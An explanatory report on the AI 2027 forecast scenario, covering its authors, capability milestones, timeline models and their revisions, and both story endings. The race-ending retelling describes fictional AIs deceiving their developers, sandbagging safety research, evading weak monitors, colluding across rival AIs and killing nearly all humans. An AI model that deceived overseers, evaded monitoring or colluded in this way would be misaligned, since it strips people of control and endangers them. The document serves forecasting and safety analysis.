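# When AI 2027 dates an AI takeover, and how its authors revised their forecasts

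## What AI 2027 is and what its dates mean

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the course of artificial intelligence, published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. It is a forecast in the form of a story. The story begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which automates its programming and then its research. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of 2027, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. By 2030 it controls the world and kills nearly everyone.

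AI 2027 dates the killing in its story to 2030, and its authors were never confident that even superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The magazine *Inc* later got both points wrong in the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027".

### The authors and how they worked

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of AI 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it as a volunteer, so that "the fun parts of the text are his and the boring parts are ours." Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting contest. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard.

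In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post that forecast the next five years of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He argued that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events follow from what came before. The post stopped at 2026 with a promise to continue, and *AI 2027* is the continuation.

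The old post has a good reputation. It foresaw models that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million and American export controls on AI chips. Alexander also listed misses in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The export controls came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI learned the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and a predicted wave of AI propaganda never arrived. The record is impressive for a forecast made in 2021, but it covers years in which AI did little to speed up AI research, and the 2027 part of the new scenario depends on that speedup.

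The team kept the forward-writing method. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. In each exercise, eight to fourteen players spend four hours acting as companies and governments. The game starts in the story's April 2027, just after an American company has automated coding and China has stolen a copy of the AI. The team chose that moment because it is the last one in the story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. They could learn something from the exercises about what people might do once such an AI exists, but nothing about when it will exist, since every game starts with the AI already built.

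The authors first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain races ahead, which they say they were not aiming for. They then went back to a decision point in the autumn of 2027, when the company has evidence that its AI is working against it, and wrote a second branch in which the company slows down and humans keep control. Lifland gave some of the reasons in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. The team wanted to see what success would look like, and worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which solving the safety problem takes longer than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable.

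Lifland also described a problem with any story that picks the likeliest event at each step. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a story will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. AI 2027 therefore deliberately includes some individually unlikely events, and Lifland later thought it had probably included too few.

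Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (the period from full coding automation to superintelligence), AI goals and security. Roughly speaking, the team calculated the computing figures first and wrote the story around them. According to Lifland, the timelines and takeoff forecasts mostly came later and served to explain the team's reasoning. These forecasts somewhat influenced the spacing of the milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting.

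### The milestones

The authors date AI progress by a series of thresholds. Two thresholds in the table, AC and TED-AI, come from their later work and have no date in the original story.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Automated coder (AC) | Enough coding that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | none |
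| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researchers | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, far better than the best humans | November 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | none |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans | December 2027 |

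The full definitions are stricter than the short descriptions. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman coder by what a company could do with the AI using 5% of its computing power. The company must be able to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's top coder. Coding here means building and running experiments. Choosing which experiments are worth running is a separate skill, called research taste, which an AI that has only mastered coding may lack. A superhuman AI researcher has both skills. In the April 2025 version, it also had to be thirty times faster and thirty times more numerous than the humans it matched.

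In December 2025 the team changed its headline milestone from superhuman coder (SC) to automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines AC without SC's factors of thirty. An AI is an automated coder if a present-day AI company could replace all its human coders with it, give it 5% of the company's computing power, and still move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

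SC and AC are therefore close but not identical. AC is easier to reach, so a forecaster who once gave even odds of an SC by 2030 and now gives even odds of an AC by 2030 has moved to a later view, although the year is the same. SAR forecasts are also hard to compare over time, because the authors dropped its factors of thirty at the same time.

Beyond SAR the definitions measure how far the AI stands above people. For SIAR, the December 2025 version places the company's human researchers on a bell curve. The AI's lead over the best researcher must be twice the best researcher's lead over the median one:

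SIAR − best = 2 × (best − median)

If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a SIAR is nine above it. No human is that far above the median, so the number marks a point on a scale, and nobody could check it by giving the AI an exam.

An AI qualifies as TED-AI if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States, though not necessarily all at once. When the authors give a year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), they now mean TED-AI. To qualify as ASI, an AI must be as far above the best human at those same jobs as a SIAR is above the best researcher, with the median professional as the baseline.

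### The progress multiplier

The dates in the table fall close together because, in the story, each AI speeds up the research that leads to the next. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier." In the story's early 2026, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5, meaning it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without it.

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Companies also improve their AI by buying more computing power, but the multiplier doesn't include those gains. The AI Futures Project estimated that each source accounts for about half of current progress. So when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, while its computing power grows at the usual rate, overall AI progress is only about five times faster than normal.

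The multiplier includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so it is much smaller than the speed-up of any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only about five times faster. Some later forecasts rely on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human coding work, which is different from the multiplier. The two are easier to confuse now that the authors have renamed the multiplier "AI R&D uplift".

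A multiplier is also relative to what human researchers would have achieved from the same starting point. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days until there were no improvements left to find. If human researchers would have reached that limit in five to ten years, AI research would reach it in 18 to 37 days, at the same final cost.

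### The most likely year and the even-odds year

A forecast of when something will happen is a spread of probabilities over many years. People may summarise it with the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

For a technology that might be close, the two usually differ. It cannot arrive earlier than today, but it can be late by decades, so the spread has a long tail on the right. Take a made-up forecast from the start of 2026:

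| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Any later year | 37%, thinly spread | 100% |

The mode is 2027, because no other single year has as much as 20%. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. So 2027 is this forecaster's most likely year, even though they give only a 30% chance of arrival by the end of it.

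When work on AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later still, but 2027 remained the single year he thought most likely, and it was at or near the most likely year for the rest of the team. Alexander admitted at launch that they kept the year partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

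Alexander's explanation was on his blog, and the scenario's front page had nothing so direct until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. The authors then added a note there that says, "2027 was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and describes their medians as "somewhat longer". By then, a great many people had read the title as a prediction.

The confusion continued around the turn of the year, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that the reporters had compared his old mode with a new figure of a different kind. By that comparison, even a forecaster who had not changed his mind would seem to have pushed back his forecast, by two years in the made-up example above.

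Some of the new figures were also not ordinary medians. The team's computer model has many uncertain inputs, such as the growth of computing power. The team can run it thousands of times with varying inputs and take the median of the resulting dates, or set every input to its median and run it once. These methods can give noticeably different dates, and both dates can differ from an author's "all-things-considered" median, which adds personal judgement about whatever the model leaves out.

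### Three dates for a takeover

All of these medians are for AI capabilities. A takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world against human wishes, is a further event, and its date can mean three things.

One question is when an AI could take over, which depends mostly on its abilities. In the race ending, the AI that eventually takes over becomes superintelligent in December 2027. The milestones are most relevant to this question, but they are still only a rough guide, because nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be.

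Another possible date is when people could no longer stop the takeover. Lifland placed this "point of no return" in late 2027 or at the end of that year, when life in the story still looks normal to most people. The date depends on the AI, but also on how much a company and a government have handed over to it and whether anyone with the power to shut it down still wants to. In November 2020, years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo gave about even odds of a point of no return by 2030. The team's later history of his AGI medians uses that statement as its entry for the month, so even in its own records the team has not always kept the point of no return separate from the arrival of AGI.

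The last date is when the AI acts. In the story it waits until 2030, when robots have built enough industry for it to survive without people. It gives up little by waiting, because by then nobody can stop it.

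## The race ending, from automated coding in 2027 to takeover in 2030

Nearly all the events that decide the race ending happen in 2027. OpenBrain's researchers still direct their AIs in January, but by December the AIs are advising the government and nobody at the company can follow the AIs' work. The AIs start killing people two and a half years later, in mid-2030.

The authors had less evidence for 2027 than for the period before it. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From January 2027, the AIs in the story speed up research so much that these trends steepen. AI 2027 warns that events could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. At a fifth of the speed, the story's events for 2027 would last until the end of 2031.

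### From Agent-2 to a superhuman coder

In January OpenBrain is training Agent-2, which is almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments. Its research taste is weaker, matching a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, whereas the previous model, Agent-1, doubled it. Each human researcher now effectively manages a team of AIs.

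The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and survive on its own if it escaped the company's computers, but nobody knows whether it would try. OpenBrain keeps the model secret from the public and tells only a few dozen American officials what it can do.

Chinese spies also know this, and in February China steals the model. The copy goes to DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese AI company, which has about half of OpenBrain's computing power. The theft keeps DeepCent close, and by autumn anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to answer the objection that DeepCent is only two months behind.

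In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain find two better methods. One lets an AI reason in long lists of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese", instead of words. A model that reasons in text passes forward about 17 bits of information with each word or piece of a word, and neuralese could carry over a thousand times more. People cannot read it, so OpenBrain loses its easiest way of checking what its AI is thinking. The authors were not sure of this step, and they write that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest English.

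The other method is a training loop. OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get better work from an AI than the AI would produce quickly, for example by running many copies and keeping the best answers. OpenBrain then trains a new AI to produce work of that quality straight away, and repeats the process with the new AI.

OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and uses 6% of its computing power to run 200,000 copies. About four copies work together as one coder, so the workforce equals 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed.

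Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times faster than it would be without AI, a little less than the fivefold speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed for a superhuman coder in their forecast. Extra coders help less and less when the company cannot run more experiments, and Agent-3 still has poor research taste. The overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power, roughly doubles.

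OpenBrain spends the spring training Agent-3 in the skills it lacks. By June the multiplier is 10 and most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute, though research would still slow by half if the whole staff left. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. In August OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. American officials have begun planning for an AI that turns against its makers, and they agree with OpenBrain on an emergency system for shutting down datacentres.

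### Agent-4 and the committee's vote

Agent-4 appears in September. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about fifty times human thinking speed, so each does roughly a year of work every week. AI 2027's table of milestones dates the superhuman AI researcher to August, but the one-month difference doesn't affect the later plot.

By this point the AIs have been becoming less aligned with their makers' wishes for some time. AI 2027 describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned and Agent-3 as misaligned, but not working against OpenBrain, the company that built it. OpenBrain trains its models to succeed at hard tasks and to be honest, but it can check honesty only in narrow areas, such as machine learning problems with clear answers. Elsewhere, a claim that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one, so Agent-3 learns to produce work that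 looks good.

Agent-4 goes through much more of this training. It ends up wanting to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and prevent anyone from shutting it down. It knows that OpenBrain wants something else, and it is willing to deceive the company. It hardly cares about human welfare. In a note, the AI Futures Project calls this last point uncertain and says such an AI might well care about people to some extent. This matters a great deal because an AI that cared even a little about people could take control of the world and leave them alive.

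Agent-4 does not try to escape. OpenBrain is going to let it design the next model, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

The company's researchers then find evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, which suggests that Agent-4 had been holding back. Tools that measure its internal activity warn that it is thinking about deception and takeover, sometimes during work that gives it no reason to, though these tools are known for false alarms. The researchers have also built some deliberately misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or correct the misalignment.

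In a note on this scene, AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such an AI. If nobody did, OpenBrain would have no decision to make and the story would have only one ending.

The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. In October someone leaks its memo to the *New York Times*, and the public and Congress are furious. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers point out to the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against OpenBrain. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would lose a two-month lead over China unless the United States sabotaged DeepCent or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training, closer monitoring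 and almost full speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

### Agent-5 and whose goals it serves

OpenBrain makes some quick changes to Agent-4's training, which remove the warning signs without fixing the problem. About ten people in the secret part of the company work on alignment. They are outnumbered by 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which now run at sixty times human thinking speed.

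Agent-4 has its own alignment problem, because it has to give Agent-5 goals that suit Agent-4. This is difficult because Agent-4 has a jumble of conflicting drives and is not sure which of them it would keep on reflection. It puts the question off and builds Agent-5 with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 does not share Agent-4's love of research. In practice, it works to gain power and remove threats so that Agent-4 can decide later what it wants.

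OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. It is far enough beyond the best human researcher to count as a superintelligent AI researcher, and it can quickly teach itself to outdo top experts in other fields. The company runs 400,000 copies with a shared memory. It still uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, so OpenBrain struggles to justify paying for them and leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job. The committee sees only good results and gives Agent-5 more freedom.

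China's leader makes one more attempt to stop the race, offering large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him by arguing that the AIs are misaligned. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the President they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

In December Agent-5 is superintelligent. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders talk to it for hours a day, and it uses good advice and small political favours to gain influence over them. AI 2027 deliberately avoids assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

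### The two AIs make a deal

By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has been thinking at about 200 times human speed for half a year, so its copies have about 100 years of shared history. Agent-5 still needs permission for important decisions, but officials nearly always grant it. OpenBrain has released Agent-5 to the public. Many people lose their jobs, but they don't mind because the economy is growing very fast and the government shares the proceeds generously. People who warned about AI are mocked because none of the disasters they predicted has happened.

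Only DeepCent's new AI, DeepCent-2, understands the situation. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to help each other against the humans.

Each country's AI then tells its military that the other country is building terrible new weapons. Both governments respond by setting up special economic zones, where AIs plan the factories and ordinary regulations do not apply. The zones make weapons and consumer goods, but most of their new capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. The zones would double in size in about a year on their own, and trade with the human economy makes them grow faster.

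The AIs help end the arms race once it has given them an industrial base. In 2029 the United States and China make peace on terms the AIs propose. Both countries agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together and which is supposed to want everyone to flourish. International monitors watch as each country replaces its chips.

The compromise is genuine, but it is between the two AIs, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart. Consensus-1 serves them both, and Agent-5 serves Agent-4, so the main winner is Agent-4, the model that OpenBrain's safety team caught in September 2027.

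By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they wanted to, but people trust them more with each week that passes without incident. Consensus-1 cares more about certainty than speed, so it keeps waiting while its position improves.

By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and they need more room. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build where people live, and it builds around them for about three months. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much in the way and kills nearly all of them, most within hours, and then the few survivors. It keeps scans of its victims' brains. Afterwards it covers the Earth with datacentres and laboratories, in line with what Agent-4 had always enjoyed doing.

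### Where the three takeover dates fall

The table lists these events alongside the three meanings of a takeover date. The multipliers for November and December come from the AI Futures Project's short version of the story, which gives none for later years.

| Date | Leading AI | Multiplier | What people could still do | Takeover date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly a top research engineer | 3 | Direct all the research | |
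| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | Choose the experiments and manage the AIs | |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with more training | 10 | Contribute ideas, if they are among the best researchers | |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 | Barely follow the research, but find signs of misalignment | |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | 60–70 | Vote to stop using it | |
| November 2027 | Agent-5, a superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | Refuse it more freedom, or accept China's offer | |
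| December 2027 | Agent-5, a superintelligence | 2,000 | Probably still pull the plug | The AI could attempt a takeover; point of no return |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5, far beyond any human | – | Approve its decisions | |
| Late 2029 | Consensus-1 | – | Nothing that would stop it | |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 | – | Nothing | The AI acts |

Two of the three dates fall in December 2027, for different reasons. AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup that month, but that people could probably still shut it down if it tried, so this is only a weak form of the ability to take over. The story doesn't date the point at which a violent takeover becomes very likely to succeed. That point must fall between the start of 2028 and late 2029, when everyone can see that humans would lose.

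The point of no return comes before the takeover. After December 2027, the people who could order a shutdown depend on Agent-5's advice and do not want to shut it down, so it does not need to win a fight to keep running. AI 2027 calls that December "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

One could also argue for an earlier date. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a 2020 essay by Kokotajlo, defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce the danger lose the ability to reduce it by much. On that definition, a good candidate is the October vote, after which the safety team can do little except hope that the problem was never real. However, the President could still have accepted China's offer in November, so the danger was not yet beyond everyone's control. Either way, the point of no return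 comes more than two years before the AI acts.

### Where the slowdown ending departs

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 the opposite way. Everything before the vote is the same in both endings, including Agent-4 and its goals.

OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so that they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They question copies of Agent-4 separately about its earlier research, and the copies cannot agree on a story, so their answers contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 hid important discoveries it had made about how AIs think, so that it could use them to make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down on this evidence.

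The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way, but it cannot plot without someone noticing. It is also weaker, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached.

The change costs OpenBrain its lead, and by December DeepCent has caught up. To make up for this, the President closes the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. This puts the company back in the lead. In January 2028 it has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Safer-3, with a multiplier of 200, follows in February, and Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April.

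The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by four months but does not end the race. Both countries still build robot factories and weapons. DeepCent-2 is misaligned in this ending too, and in July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs again design a joint successor called Consensus-1, and both countries again replace their chips. But in this ending Safer-4 is loyal to people and reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 settles for a share of the resources in space, and humanity survives.

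People could not tell which ending they were in from the date superintelligence arrived. The slowdown ending reaches superintelligence in April 2028, which is also the median in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, and that forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no deliberate slowdown. The race ending reaches it in December 2027, four months before that median, and the AI Futures Project's index of supplements dates superintelligence in the scenario to 2028. The outcome depends on whether the AI that designs the superintelligence is loyal to people, and in the story a single vote decides this.

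In the slowdown ending, only the Oversight Committee, by then ten to twenty executives and officials, decides what Safer-4 may do. The committee could hand that power to Congress and the public or keep it for good, and AI 2027 treats both futures as plausible. Its short version calls this part "OpenBrain Committee takeover". This report's dates don't count it as a takeover, because people remain in charge, but even an aligned superintelligence can leave most people with no say.

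The good ending depends on a lot of luck. OpenBrain goes from a misaligned AI to an aligned one in about three months, and the authors concede that their assumptions about how hard this would be are optimistic. Agent-4 also lets the company switch it off. A later scenario from the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), calls it plausible that Agent-4 would resist. It also gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A company with a one-month lead could not expect to stay ahead if it spent October building a weaker model.

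The authors recommend neither ending. They prefer the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but they reject many of the choices people make afterwards in both endings. In July 2026 they published their own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies disclose more and spread power across more companies and countries. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, about twelve years later than in the race ending.

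## How the authors dated the superhuman coder, and the errors found in 2025

In the race ending, every later milestone follows from the superhuman coder that OpenBrain builds in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the story, contains the research behind that date. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and interned part-time at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, added estimates from three professional forecasters.

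The forecasters all estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder in-house. They assumed no pandemic or nuclear war, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. Lifland and Jurkovic built two models, then used their judgement to adjust the results for factors the models left out.

### Extending METR's trend

METR gives AI models software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it completes with an 80% success rate. The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes.

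METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months from 2024. Both trends are straight lines on a graph where each step upwards is a doubling, and as the AI Futures Project wrote in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start." Lifland and Jurkovic had to weigh the slower trend, which had more data behind it, against the faster, more recent one. They settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2.5 and 9 months.

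They also had to decide how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs, and they disagreed widely. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the figure to ten years for METR's tasks, because those tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code, which made them slow. In one comparison, such people took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than people who knew it. Lifland was very unsure of the ten-year figure, and his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

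The last big choice was the shape of the curve. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic made each doubling 10% shorter, so the first takes 4.5 months, the next about 4.1 and the one after that about 3.6. If T is the length of the first doubling and each doubling takes r times as long as the last, then n doublings take:

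exponential: n × T

superexponential: T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

A working year is 2,000 hours, so going from 15 minutes to ten years means multiplying the time horizon by 80,000, which takes about 16.3 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, that is 73 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3), or about 37 months, which makes the date three years earlier.

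The table does the same sum for both forecasters' thresholds, counting from March 2025.

| Growth | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | Late 2030 | Late 2034 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | Late 2028 | Spring 2031 |
| 4.5 months at first, each doubling 10% shorter | Summer 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times longer than Jurkovic's. This difference adds almost four years to the forecast on the seven-month trend, but about eight months on the superexponential curve.

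Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential curves a 45% chance each and left 10% for growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough to count as a superhuman coder, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they sell. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the date forward on every curve, including the one they called exponential.

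With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of August 2027 and an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. Jurkovic's median was also in 2027.

### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put much more weight on the other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It accounts directly for the differences between test tasks and real work, so he didn't need to inflate the time horizon to cover them.

This model starts from RE-Bench, a METR test of seven problems in AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic used five, dropping one because an AI could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI score was about 0.6. They counted the test as saturated at 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. A curve through past scores reached that level in 2026.

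An AI that saturates RE-Bench could not replace a company's programmers, because the benchmark's problems involve little code and an automatic score shows the AI how well it is doing. The forecasters therefore listed what else the AI would have to learn and estimated how many months each step would take at the pace of progress in 2024.

| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
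|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
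| Cost and speed | All this with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | Whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a guide, because the simulation draws each gap from a wide, lopsided range. Lifland's range for the feedback gap, for example, ran from 0.8 to 45 months. He got it by multiplying three rough guesses with the help of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the answer because it "seems roughly right". He had little alternative, since nobody had measured how long it takes to teach an AI to work without feedback. But much of this model is guesswork, and the decimal places make it look more precise than it is.

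The simulation then shortens the gaps, because AI speeds up research as it improves. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, while Jurkovic expected 5.5. Lifland's figure was higher than the fivefold guess in the takeoff forecast, and he assumed that the first superhuman coder would also have better research taste than most researchers. Without these speed-ups, his median would have been about four years later.

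FutureSearch got a median of January 2032 from the same model. Its *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorsed the method and called 2027 "conceivable", but disagreed about the inputs. FutureSearch thought AIs would reach month-long tasks sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic expected, but that nearly everything after that would take longer, especially learning to work without feedback. In a real company, an AI with no score to improve has to work out what dozens of people want when their goals are unclear and keep changing. It also has to decide which approach to try and how to divide the work among a team of agents. FutureSearch doubted there would be enough training data for very large codebases, and thought making artificial data could be a huge challenge.

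### The medians in April 2025

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | Overall median | Overall 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | August 2027 | December 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | – | January 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo | – | – | 2028 | – |

Every forecaster who ran a model gave an overall median later than the model's. Lifland chose a later date because he thought the models might be confused or leave something out, and because other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later years. FutureSearch likewise said of its own forecast that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Both teams thought it quite likely that something outside the model would cause a long delay.

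Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, did not co-write its supplementary timelines forecast, but the supplement's benchmarks-and-gaps argument was the main reason he moved his own forecast from 2027 to 2028. He made the change in February 2025, after more than two years at 2027, as the AI Futures Project later recorded. When he published AI 2027 two months later, he already thought its story was probably too fast.

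### The correction of May to July 2025

The first big correction came on 7 May 2025, when Lifland revised both models after suggestions from Peter Johnson, an outside critic. The most important change was to allow properly for diminishing returns, because each further improvement takes more work once researchers have found the easier ones. In the revised version, every doubling of the total research effort so far brings the same amount of progress. That change alone moved the median of the time-horizon model by 13 months.

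Lifland also changed the superexponential curve so that the acceleration could begin later, once AIs could handle longer tasks. This added another five months to the time-horizon model's forecast. After these and some smaller changes, that model's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

The team was slow to tell readers about the revision, which appeared on the forecast's own page in June without an announcement. In July the AI Futures Project added a note to the story itself, saying that updates had pushed the median back by 1.5 years and that 2027 was still "a serious possibility". Lifland put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 25–40% in the revised models.

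### A curve that reaches infinity

On 19 June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. It dealt mainly with the original April version, which had only about 300 lines of code, and objected most to the superexponential curve.

In the formula above, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows, so the total time never exceeds T / (1 − r). With the forecast's numbers, that limit is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. An AI on this curve from March 2025 would therefore complete every doubling, and reach an infinite time horizon, by December 2028. The starting time horizon doesn't affect this date, because it isn't part of T / (1 − r). As titotal pointed out, an AI could start at one nanosecond and still reach a trillion years before the end of 2029.

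A Reddit user had tried something similar by changing the starting time horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035 because the exponential half of the forecast responded as expected, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

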